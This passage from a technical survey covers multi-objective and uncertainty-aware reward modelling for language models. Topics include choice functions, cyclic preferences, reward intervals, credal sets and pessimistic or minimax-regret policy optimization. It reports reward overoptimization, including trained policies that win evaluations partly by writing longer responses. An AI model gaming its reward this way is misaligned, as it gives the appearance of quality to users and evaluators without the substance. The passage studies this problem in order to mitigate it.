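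Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the network on 14 artificial problems, most of them from standard test suites for optimization with several objectives. Each problem had 40,960 sets of ten items, and the true objectives determined which items were chosen. The score was the average of the share of chosen items that the network also chose and the share of rejected items that it also rejected. The network beat random selection, which scores 50%, on all 14 problems and exceeded 90% on five. Without the third term, its results were significantly worse. The network always had two utilities, even on problems with five objectives, which may explain some of the weaker results.

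### Gaussian-process choice functions

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga replace the network with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values, and it provides a margin of error with each estimate. Every utility $u_1,\dots,u_d$ gets its own process. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and σ for the judge's imprecision, the probability that $x$ beats $y$ on every utility is

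$$D(x,y) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the judge chooses the subset $C$ and rejects the subset $R$, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{\{x,y\}\subseteq C}\!\big(1-D(x,y)-D(y,x)\big)\;\prod_{y\in R}\Big(1-\prod_{x\in C}\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\Big).$$

The first product requires that no chosen item beats another chosen item on every utility. The second requires that, for each rejected item, at least one chosen item beats it on every utility. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (2021) had already built a likelihood from the same two conditions.

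With the scores in the table and σ = 1, the model gives a 96% chance that the judge chooses both A and B. For A+ against A, it gives a 29% chance that the judge chooses only A+, 21% for only A and 50% for both. A+ would need to lead A by about 2 on each utility to raise the 29% to 95%, so these utilities may not match real criteria either.

With one utility, $D(x,y)$ and $D(y,x)$ always sum to one, so any choice of two items has zero probability, which makes it easy to detect that one utility isn't enough. To choose the number of utilities, the researchers start with one and add more until the model's predictions of held-out choices stop improving. They tried this on five datasets, each with three measured outcomes. On a 3D-printing dataset, which measured roughness, tensile strength and elongation, the predictive score (higher is better) was −16,335 with one utility, −186 with two, −152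 with three and −160 with four. The method selected three utilities for every dataset in all five repetitions, though on one dataset the scores were close, at −136 with three utilities and −138 with two.

The next experiment used the same datasets to compare the model with a Gaussian process that has one utility function. The single-utility model can't learn from a choice of "both", so the researchers turned each incomparable pair into a forced choice. They either chose an item at random or picked the one that was better on two of the three outcomes.

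| Dataset | Several utilities | One utility, majority of outcomes | One utility, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing (AM) | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | 93% | 89% | 80% |

These accuracies are weaker evidence for several utilities than they look. The outcomes are real measurements, but the researchers generated the choices with the same Pareto rule that they built into their model. If they also tested the single-utility model on choices decided by coin flips, some of its test labels were unpredictable. They acknowledge in a footnote that one utility does as well as several when conflicts are resolved with fixed weights. The advantage of several utilities thus depends on judges resolving conflicts inconsistently, as does the argument against forced choice.

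In a repeat of ten of Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier's problems, the Gaussian processes clearly beat the neural network, which often learned utilities that didn't fit even its training data. But Gaussian processes are harder to scale, because the basic method stores and inverts a matrix for each utility, with one row and one column per item. For the roughly 80,000 responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, each matrix would have 6.4 billion entries, so a developer would need one of the approximations that Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga mention.

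### Incomparability grows with the number of criteria

Suppose a model scores responses on $K$ criteria that are continuous and independent of one another. One random response beats another on all of them with probability $2^{-K}$, and the reverse is equally likely, so one of the two dominates with probability

$$2 \cdot 2^{-K} = 2^{1-K}.$$

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the same formula and notes that the share of undominated options rises as criteria are added. The table applies the formula to a GRPO group of 64 responses, which contains 2,016 pairs.

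| Criteria | Chance that one response dominates the other | Ranked pairs, on average | Undominated responses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,016 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1,008 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 504 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 126 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 4 | 61.2 |

With ten criteria, Pareto dominance leaves a policy almost nothing to learn from.

The Gaussian-process likelihood also tends to treat two responses with identical utilities as incomparable. With two utility functions, it gives a 50% chance that the judge chooses both responses, and with ten, the chance is 99.8%.

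Real criteria are seldom independent. Dominance is more common when they are positively correlated and rarer when the correlation is negative. If the scores are normally distributed and every two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of dominance is $2/(K+1)$, which is 1/3 for five criteria and 2/11 for ten, compared with 1/16 and 1/512 under independence.

Relying on correlation between criteria assumes that the correlation reflects the responses and will last. A judge who likes a response may rate it highly on everything, which makes the scores correlate even when the qualities they measure don't. Training could also weaken a real correlation, because once a policy has stopped producing responses that are bad in every way, the remaining differences are more likely to be trade-offs.

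Restricting the weights is a more direct remedy. With two independent, normally distributed criteria on the same scale, limiting each weight to between 40% and 60% raises the share of ranked pairs from 50% to 87%. In the short-story example, A now ranks above C, because A scores at least 1.8 at any permitted weight and C always scores 1.5. But C is more encouraging, so this ranking relies on a judgement that A's extra thoroughness makes up for its being less encouraging.

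The limits on the weights need to be justified. The criteria also need a common unit, because doubling every encouragement score would change which pairs are ranked. Pareto dominance doesn't need one, since it depends only on the order within each criterion. If the limits allow only a single weighting, the model becomes an ordinary reward model.

### Cycles are a different problem

Using several criteria can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose responses a, b and c score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three criteria. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each on two of the three criteria. A judge who goes by the majority of criteria therefore has cyclic preferences, while one who applies Pareto dominance finds all three responses incomparable.

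Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed their general preference model to represent such cycles. It gives each response a vector $v$ instead of a score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that a judge prefers $x$ to $y$ are

$$s(x \succ y) = v_{x,1}\,v_{y,2} - v_{x,2}\,v_{y,1}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the formula's sign. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a difference of scores, as in Bradley–Terry. Three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

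With more dimensions, the model can fit any pattern of pairwise probabilities. It can fit the short-story example with B+, the improved version of B, by using one pair of dimensions for the blunt answers and another for the encouraging ones. A+ then beats A, B+ beats B, and every other pair gets a probability of one half. But the model assigns a probability to every pair, so it can't mark a pair as incomparable. Models based on Pareto dominance can, but they can't represent a cycle because dominance is transitive.

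On four datasets built to contain cycles, the general preference model correctly predicted 100% of preferences in new pairings from the training data, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. A single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right. On RewardBench, replacing Bradley–Terry with the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

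Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model and compared their responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. In all 12 comparisons, across two model sizes, two training methods and three rounds of training, the policies trained with the general preference model had a higher win rate but wrote longer responses. After correction for length, their win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In the last round of one setting, their responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the other policy, and their length-corrected win rate was 39.0%, compared with 40.4%. At least some of the extra wins therefore probably came from length, and representing cycles did not stop the policies from exploiting length.

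## Estimating reward intervals and sets of reward functions

In the previous section, each utility in a set stood for a criterion, a person or a weighting. A reward set instead contains rival estimates of one reward function that fit the available judgements about equally well. The lowest and highest scores that its members give a response form that response's reward interval. An interval takes only two numbers to store, but intervals don't show which scores for different responses came from the same member. A ranking based on intervals can therefore fail to order two responses even when every member ranks them the same way.

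### Three ways to build bounds

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting values, training samples or settings. The interval for a response is the mean of the members' scores plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three members score a response 2, 5 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so a multiplier of 2 gives an interval from −1 to 11. Training many full-size language models takes a lot of compute, so the members often share one model and differ only in a small network on top (a head) or in small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). Members that share a model can also share its mistakes, which don't widen the interval.

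Another method keeps a single reward model and puts a probability distribution on the weights of its last layer. If $z$ is the vector by which the model represents a prompt and response, the reward is $\theta^\top z$. Before training, each weight in θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. A Laplace approximation then fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, and the standard deviation of a response's reward is

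$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum w\,(z_c - z_r)(z_c - z_r)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, with $z_c$ for the chosen response and $z_r$ for the rejected one. Each pair adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The factor $w$ is at most 1/4 and is largest for pairs with close scores.

Split conformal calibration has a coverage guarantee, but it needs ratings, because a comparison doesn't provide a reward to check the model against. Researchers hold out $n$ rated responses from training, record how far the model's prediction is from each rating, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For an error rate δ, the margin $q$ is the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, and the interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus $q$. With 999 held-out ratings and δ = 10%, $q$ is the 900th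 smallest error.

The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 1,000 examples were equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 900 and therefore within the margin. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

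The 90% coverage is an average over prompts, so the intervals could contain nearly all ratings on easy prompts and far fewer on hard ones. Policy training also breaks exchangeability, because a trained policy writes responses unlike those the judges rated. Even before the policy changes, about six of the 64 intervals in a GRPO group would miss their ratings on average. A policy that favours high scores will favour responses whose intervals are too high.

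The basic method gives every response an interval of the same width. Researchers can instead divide each error by the ensemble's standard deviation for that response before sorting, then multiply $q$ by the standard deviation for the new response. This keeps the guarantee and makes intervals wider where the ensemble members disagree more. Quantile reward models such as UARM, which a later section covers, predict quantiles directly.

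### Credal sets and the imprecise Plackett–Luce model

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, used in place of a single distribution. Adam, Van Camp and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to rankings in *Inferring from an imprecise Plackett–Luce model*. The ordinary Plackett–Luce model gives each item one strength, whereas the imprecise version keeps a set of admissible strength vectors.

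One way to choose this set is to divide each vector's likelihood by that of the best-fitting vector, then keep every vector whose ratio is at least a cutoff β. Lower cutoffs admit more vectors, while β = 1 keeps only the best fit, which gives the ordinary model.

The model ranks one item above another only when the first is stronger in every admissible vector. Adam and colleagues justify this rule by swapping two items in a complete ranking. If the weaker item is ahead, the swap makes the ranking more probable, whatever the strengths of the other items. When the same item is weaker in every admissible vector, a ranking that puts it ahead is therefore not the most probable under any of them.

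The table shows the rule applied to two responses with a cutoff of 0.15. The model does not rank the pair if a preference probability of 0.5 is still admissible.

| Comparisons that A won | Best estimate of A's chance | Relative likelihood of an even chance | Imprecise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.44 | Leaves the pair open |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.0003 | A above B |
| 550 of 1,000 | 55% | 0.007 | A above B |

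Cheng and colleagues' thresholded Plackett–Luce model does not account for the number of judgements. With a threshold of 60%, it would rank a pair after 7 wins out of 10 but abstain after 550 wins out of 1,000.

Sometimes only an interval is known for each item's strength. In an example from Adam and colleagues, item a has a strength between 3/8 and 5/8, b has a strength of exactly 1/12, c is between 1/30 and 1/5, and d is between 1/8 and 3/8. Interval dominance ranks a above b and c, and d above b, but leaves the other three pairs unordered. Five complete rankings are compatible with this partial order.

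Their exact method finds that only four of the five rankings are best under some admissible vector. It rules out the ranking d, a, b, c because strengths must sum to one. Item d can match a only if both have 3/8, which leaves 1/4 for b and c. Since b has 1/12, c must have 1/6, so c ranks ahead of b. Neither the separate intervals nor the partial order can express this dependence between pairs.

The exact method builds rankings one item at a time and drops a partial sequence as soon as no admissible vector supports it. With wide intervals it may have to visit all $n!$ rankings, so only the pairwise rule is practical for a group of 64 responses. Adam and colleagues approximated the admissible set in their experiments with 200 strength vectors drawn at random around the best fit. Such a sample can miss an admissible vector that would order a pair differently, so the approximation may rank slightly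 too many pairs.

*Cautious label ranking with label-wise decomposition* (2015) instead estimates an imprecise model of each label's position and derives a partial order from it. Basu, Destercke and Quost propose another way to estimate the strengths in *A robust Bayesian estimation approach for the imprecise Plackett-Luce model*. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) constructs confidence sets for the ranks, which a likelihood cutoff doesn't provide. However, its design for Plackett–Luce data presents every subset of a given size equally often, which would take at least 2,016 comparisons per prompt for pairs from a group of 64 responses.

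### Interval dominance and unanimity

An ensemble of reward models can use the same unanimity rule and rank a pair only when every member ranks it the same way. Suppose three members score two responses as follows.

| Member | First response | Second response | Difference | Chance that judges prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 73% |

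The first response has an interval from 2 to 8 and the second from 1 to 7. The intervals overlap, so interval dominance does not rank the pair, even though all three members score the first response higher by the same amount.

The members differ only by a constant, which comparisons can't determine under Bradley–Terry, so training does little to make their constants agree. Adding 100 to all of one member's scores would make both intervals very wide without changing any comparison.

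The Bayesian last layer has the same problem. Suppose the first entry of $z$ describes only the prompt and equals 1 for every response, while the second describes the response. Suppose also that λ = 0.01 and there are 400 comparisons, each between responses with close scores whose second entries differ by 1. The standard deviation of each response's reward is then about 10, but that of the difference between two such responses' rewards is only 0.1. More comparisons will reduce the standard deviation of the difference but leave the other at about 10, because the first entry cancels in every comparison. A developer deciding whether to rank a pair should therefore compute the standard deviation of the difference, by replacing $z$ with $z - z'$ in the formula for $u$.

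Centring each member's scores, by subtracting their average, can remove the constant. In the table, this gives the two responses scores of 0.5 and −0.5 from all three members, so the intervals shrink to single points and no longer overlap.

Centring can't remove uncertainty that affects only some of the responses. In the short-story example, suppose one member values thoroughness and scores A at 4, A+ at 4.2 and B at 2, while another values encouragement and scores them 2, 2.2 and 4. After centring, A ranges from −0.73 to 0.60 and A+ from −0.53 to 0.80. The intervals still overlap, although both members rank A+ above A for its corrected page reference.

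If the bounds are the lowest and highest member scores, interval dominance never ranks a pair that unanimity leaves open. Bounds based on a standard deviation can rank such a pair. Suppose nine members score a response 5 and a tenth scores it 0, while all ten score another response 3. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first response has an interval from 3.7 to 5.3, so interval dominance ranks it higher even though the tenth member prefers the second.

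Unanimity always produces a partial order, because if all members rank a above b and b above c, they all rank a above c. It can also represent the case with B+, the improved version of B, which no set of intervals can represent. If one member ranks the options A+, A, B+, B from best to worst and another ranks them B+, B, A+, A, they agree only that A+ is above A and B+ is above B.

The cost is that a single badly trained member can block a ranking, and adding members can only reduce the number of ranked pairs.

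### Comparing uncertainty methods in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, a framework that researchers in Zurich published in February 2026, compares several ways of building reward intervals. It converts the lower bound $\underline r$ and upper bound $\overline r$ of each reward into bounds on the probability that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$:

$$\underline p = \sigma\big(\underline r(x,y) - \overline r(x,y')\big), \qquad \overline p = \sigma\big(\overline r(x,y) - \underline r(x,y')\big).$$

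In the three-member example, using the lowest and highest scores as bounds gives a probability between 0.7% and 99.9%, although every member's scores give 73%. These formulas combine the lowest score for one response with the highest score for the other, even when no member produced both scores.

A prediction counts as confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap, and as true if the higher score belongs to the response that judges preferred. The table shows invented results for 1,000 pairs.

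| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 50 |
| Unconfident | 200 | 150 |

The confident-true rate (CT) is 60%, the confident-false rate (CF) is 5%, and the overall accuracy $a$, which the paper calls the win rate, is 80%. The ranking score combines them:

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\text{CT}}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-a) + \alpha a}.$$

At α = 0, the score compares how often true and false predictions are confident, regardless of overall accuracy. At α = 1, it is CT minus CF. The researchers chose α = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.58 here. Shrinking every interval to a point would make all predictions confident and lower the score to 0.40. Intervals so wide that they always overlap would score 0.

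At an accuracy of 80%, counting another pair as confident raises the score only if the prediction has more than a 70% chance of being right. At 90% accuracy, the chance must exceed 77%, so the threshold is higher for more accurate models.

*RewardUQ* also checks calibration, including whether observed preference rates fall outside the predicted bounds. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass this check, so it can't identify useful intervals on its own. *RewardUQ* therefore tunes each method by choosing the settings with the highest ranking score among those with good calibration.

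They compared four methods:

| Method | What varies between reward estimates | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | A small network on top of a frozen language model | 20 |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Added weights throughout the language model, and a linear head | 8 |
| DPO with dropout | Which inputs to the final layer of a DPO policy are randomly switched off | 20 |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of the last layer | A formula replaces sampling |

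The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Some started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested the LoRA and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

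Model size and initialization mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. The ensemble of heads and the Bayesian head, which leave the language model frozen, improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. With general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback.

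Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns to overconfidence in large models, though the higher bar for accurate models may also contribute. Calibration was similar across methods, except that the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model produced much less reliable bounds.

Initialization matters largely because of the data used to train the starting model. A Skywork model had been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, so it's unsurprising that a small head on top of it did better. Developers would probably gain more from choosing a good starting model than from choosing between interval methods.

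The Bayesian head's lead needs more caution, because its intervals used a multiplier of 0.5 while the ensemble of heads and the dropout method used 2. To save computation, the researchers also left out the factor $w$ in the formula for $H$. Since $w$ is at most 1/4, this at least halves the standard deviation where data are plentiful. Narrower intervals produce more confident predictions, both correct and incorrect, so these choices may explain part of the difference between methods.

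The paper deliberately doesn't train any policies on the intervals, to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of policy training. A high ranking score therefore isn't yet evidence that a method prevents reward overoptimization.

### Interval dominance applied to answers

Interval dominance is better suited to probabilities than to rewards, because probabilities must sum to one and so have no free constant. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use it to decide when a language model should give a single answer. They train five LoRA adapters on one frozen model, each with different settings and a different sample of the data. An answer's bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities the adapters give it. The system returns a single answer if that answer's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of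 every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that interval dominance doesn't rule out.

In a worked example, the system reads a passage about Diwali and answers the question "What do they make for the event?" The table shows the probability of four possible first words under each adapter.

| First word | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
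| special | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Special | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| food | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| They | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The highest lower bound is 0.029, for "special". All four words have an upper bound above it, so interval dominance keeps all four. Unanimity would keep only "special" and "Special", because every adapter gives "special" a higher probability than "food" and "Special" a higher probability than "They". The adapters disagree only about the capital letter. Interval dominance can therefore lose comparisons on which all the adapters agree, even without a free constant.

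Manchingal and colleagues solve the capitalization problem differently. Their system generates complete answers and groups those that every adapter classifies as having the same meaning. In the example, all five candidates form a single group whose probability is at least 0.776 under every adapter. Answers the system did not generate have a combined probability of at most 0.224, so none of them can be more probable than the group. The system therefore commits to the group's answer, which is correct.

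On two multiple-choice datasets, the system committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and language model, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. When misleading or irrelevant text replaced the supporting evidence, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71% on the multiple-choice dataset OpenBookQA, and from 31–48% to 4–8% on CoQA, which has open-ended questions about a passage.

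Comparisons with other methods that use the same five adapters show how much the intervals contribute. When each method answered the 80% of CoQA questions it was most confident about, the credal system based on Gemma was 85.0% accurate. Averaging the adapters and ranking questions by entropy gave 84.5%, a difference of one answer in the 250-question test. The largest gains over this baseline were about 8 points, for Qwen on CoQA and Llama on the multiple-choice dataset ARC-Challenge. Compared with ranking by mutual information, which measures how much the adapters disagree, those gains were less than 4 points.

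Most of the benefit therefore comes from having several adapters. Interval dominance mainly helps by deciding when to commit without a tuned threshold. The paper says the rule has no hyperparameters, but the number and variety of adapters affect the result much as hyperparameters would. For a fixed list of answers, adding an adapter can only widen the intervals and make the system commit less often.

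Commitment measures agreement between adapters. In one test, the Gemma-based system committed on 38% of harmless requests and 97% of harmful ones, because every adapter tended to refuse them. Those refusals were appropriate, but adapters can agree just as strongly on an error that comes from the model they share. A reward ensemble can likewise produce a narrow interval because its members share an error.

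### What the width of an interval measures

An interval may be wide because there is too little data, because the ratings are noisy or disagree, or because a judge is uncertain about the score. More data reduces only the part of the width that comes from having too little data.

| Source of width | Example | Methods that include it | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | Nobody has judged similar responses | Ensembles, Bayesian last layers, conformal intervals | Shrinks |
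| Noise or disagreement in ratings | Half of the judges give a 1 and half give a 5 | Conformal intervals, models that predict a variance | Remains, but the estimate improves |
| A judge's own range | A judge answers "between 2 and 4" | Models trained on ranges | Remains |

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from irreducible randomness (Manchingal, 2025, *Epistemic Deep Learning*). The Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and places all the randomness in the judges' choices. *RewardUQ* therefore treats the reward intervals of its four methods as purely epistemic. Other reward models assume that the reward itself is noisy and predict its mean and variance for each response.

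A narrow ensemble interval thus doesn't show that judges agree. If a large group of judges is evenly polarized between A and B, every well-trained ensemble member will give the two nearly equal scores. Once each member's constant is removed, the intervals will be narrow, even though the preferred response depends entirely on the judge.

Conformal intervals have the opposite problem when policy training requires only the average rating. Suppose that ratings of a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect model's interval must extend 1.64 on either side of the mean to cover 90% of individual ratings. The average of 100 ratings estimates the mean to within 0.16 at the same confidence level. Training a policy with the wider interval would therefore overstate the uncertainty about the mean rating by a factor of ten.

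When judges give ranges instead of single scores, averaging can hide their uncertainty. If 1,000 judges all answer "between 2 and 4", a model trained on the midpoints will predict 3 with a very narrow interval. To keep the judges' uncertainty, the model has to learn the two ends of the range separately. Its prediction will then stay near 2 to 4 however many judges take part.

To estimate how much of an interval's width comes from a lack of data, developers can train on a quarter of the judgements and then on all of them. Statistical error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so the part of the width due to limited data should roughly halve. If the width barely changes, the cause may be noise, the judges' own ranges, differences in the members' settings or the free constant, and collecting more of the same comparisons is unlikely to help.

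## Optimizing a policy for the worst case over possible rewards

A policy trained on an ensemble's average score can still exploit one bad member. If four reward models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it 12, the average is 4, so the response beats one that all five score 3. A more cautious method would count the disagreement against the response. Researchers call this approach pessimism, and several rules based on it can pick different responses from the same reward set.

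### Four rules

| Rule | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| Mean minus spread | A high average score across the set, minus λ times the variance (or the standard deviation) of the scores |
| Lower confidence bound | A high value of a bound that the true reward should exceed with a chosen probability |
| Maximin | A high expected reward under whichever function in the set rates the policy lowest |
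| Minimax regret | A small loss, under any function in the set, compared with the best policy for that function |

With $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward set, maximin and minimax regret solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\pi \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \Big(\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\Big).$$

The expression in large brackets is the policy's regret under $r$. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) uses the same definition for decisions made on behalf of a user whose utility function is only partly known.

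A lower confidence bound is often also a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple determined by the chosen probability. A variance penalty behaves differently because variance grows with the square of the disagreement. If two members score a response 10 and 0, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. At λ = 0.5, the response gets 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which is below both scores. For scores of 5.5 and 4.5, the same penalty subtracts only 0.125.

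### Two responses on which the rules disagree

Suppose a reward set contains two functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a policy must choose between responses a and b. The table shows the scores before and after subtracting 8 from both of $r_1$'s scores.

| | Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Lowest score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | a | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
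| | b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After subtracting 8 | a | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 4 |
| | b | −4 | 4 | −1.6 | −4 | 6 |

With the original scores, maximin picks b, because b is worth at least 4 and a might be worth 0. Minimax regret picks a, because choosing a loses 4 if $r_2$ is right, while choosing b loses 6 if $r_1$ is right.

After the subtraction, maximin and the variance penalty both switch to a, although no predicted comparison has changed. Under $r_1$, judges still prefer a to b with log-odds of 6, and under $r_2$ they still prefer b to a with log-odds of 4. Maximin's choice therefore depends on the constant in each function, which comparisons can't determine. Minimax regret compares scores only within one function, so the constant cancels.

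Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, doesn't solve this problem, because GRPO subtracts it after taking the lowest score. For a group of a and b, the lowest scores give advantages of −1 for a and +1 for b before the shift, and the reverse after it.

### One worst case per response or one for the whole policy

Taking the lowest score separately for each response is more pessimistic than maximin. Suppose response x scores 10 under reward function $r_1$ and 0 under $r_2$, y scores 0 and 10, and z scores 3 under both. Ranking responses by their lowest score puts z first. But a policy that gives x half the time and y half the time has an expected reward of 5 under either function, so the maximin policy mixes x and y and never gives z.

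*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a similar example in which the optimal policy chooses at random with probability one half. If the policy can also randomize in the table's example, maximin gives *b* every time with the original scores and *a* 80% of the time after the shift. Minimax regret gives *a* 60% of the time in both cases, which lowers the maximum regret from 4 to 2.4.

The worst case also links different prompts, because one reward function must apply to all of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the best policy may depend on the starting state unless the uncertainty about each state is independent of the others. For a language model, changing the mix of training prompts could therefore change the best response to a particular prompt. Scoring each response by its own lower bound avoids this dependence but is more cautious.

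### Measuring reward from a reference

The usual repair for the free constant is to subtract the reward of a reference response from every score before looking for the worst case. With a reference policy instead of a single response, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big).$$

A constant added to one function's scores for a prompt now cancels, because it changes both terms equally. The optimum can't be negative, because the policy can always stay at the reference. It is positive only if some policy beats the reference under every function in the set, so the rule works like the unanimity rule for rankings. If the true reward is in the set, the resulting policy is at least as good as the reference.

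In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made reward models' scores comparable by recentring each model after training so that the starting policy's average reward was zero. A pessimistic method has to recentre the models during training, and every member must score the same reference responses. Otherwise, chance differences between the samples would bring back the arbitrary constants.

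The choice of reference now affects the result. In the example, if rewards are measured from b, response a scores 6 and −4 while b scores 0 under both rewards, so maximin picks b. If they are measured from a, response b scores −6 and 4 while a scores 0 under both, so maximin picks a. If the reference policy chooses each response half the time, any move towards a loses reward under $r_2$ and any move towards b loses reward under $r_1$, so the policy stays at the reference. This may be reasonable if the reference is good, but the policy also stays there if the reference is poor.

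Minimax regret effectively gives each reward function its own reference, the response it scores highest. Within a GRPO group this takes little compute, since it only requires subtracting each function's highest score in the group from all its scores, then taking the lowest result for each response. The drawback is that an unchosen response can change the choice. If a response c that scores −10 under $r_1$ and 8 under $r_2$ joins the group, the maximum regret is 8 for a, 6 for b and 20 for c, so the rule switches from a to b.

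### Minimax regret in decision processes

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to problems in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies $f(s,a)$, which measure how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is then the sum of each reward times its frequency, $r\cdot f$, and its maximum regret is

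$$MR(f,\mathcal{R}) = \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{g}\,\big(r\cdot g - r\cdot f\big),$$

where $g$ ranges over the frequencies of all possible policies. If the best achievable maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function in the set is true.

Regan and Boutilier object that maximin optimizes for the worst possible rewards even when no policy could do well under them. A reward function that gives every option a low score can determine the maximin choice, even though the agent's choice hardly matters under that function. A low score adds to a policy's regret only if another policy would have done better.

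In their experiments, each reward started with a lower and an upper bound, and the system asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least $b$?" Each answer halved one interval. The most successful method asked about wide intervals for actions that the candidate policies took often. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50.

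At that point, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always halving the widest interval instead cut the total to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the imprecision therefore did not affect which policy was best. A second problem, about allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. With the same way of choosing questions, the questions covered 12% of these combinations when guided by regret and 68% when guided by maximin.

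Regan and Boutilier let a judge answer "I'm not sure" and suggest treating that answer as a sign that the reward is within a small distance of $b$. This suits a judge who finds the two sides of the question nearly equal, but it would wrongly shrink the interval of possible rewards for a judge who has no idea.

The exact calculation needs one yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and its running time grew faster than the number of states. An approximation without those variables had an average error well under 10%. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, describe the general problem as intractable and speed up the calculation by working with the policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. Choosing among a few dozen sampled responses is far easier, but the language-model experiments below test other rules.

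### Ensembles against overoptimization

The gold-model experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which the first section described, became the standard test. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Besides reinforcement learning, they studied best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the policy away from its starting point by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed

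$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

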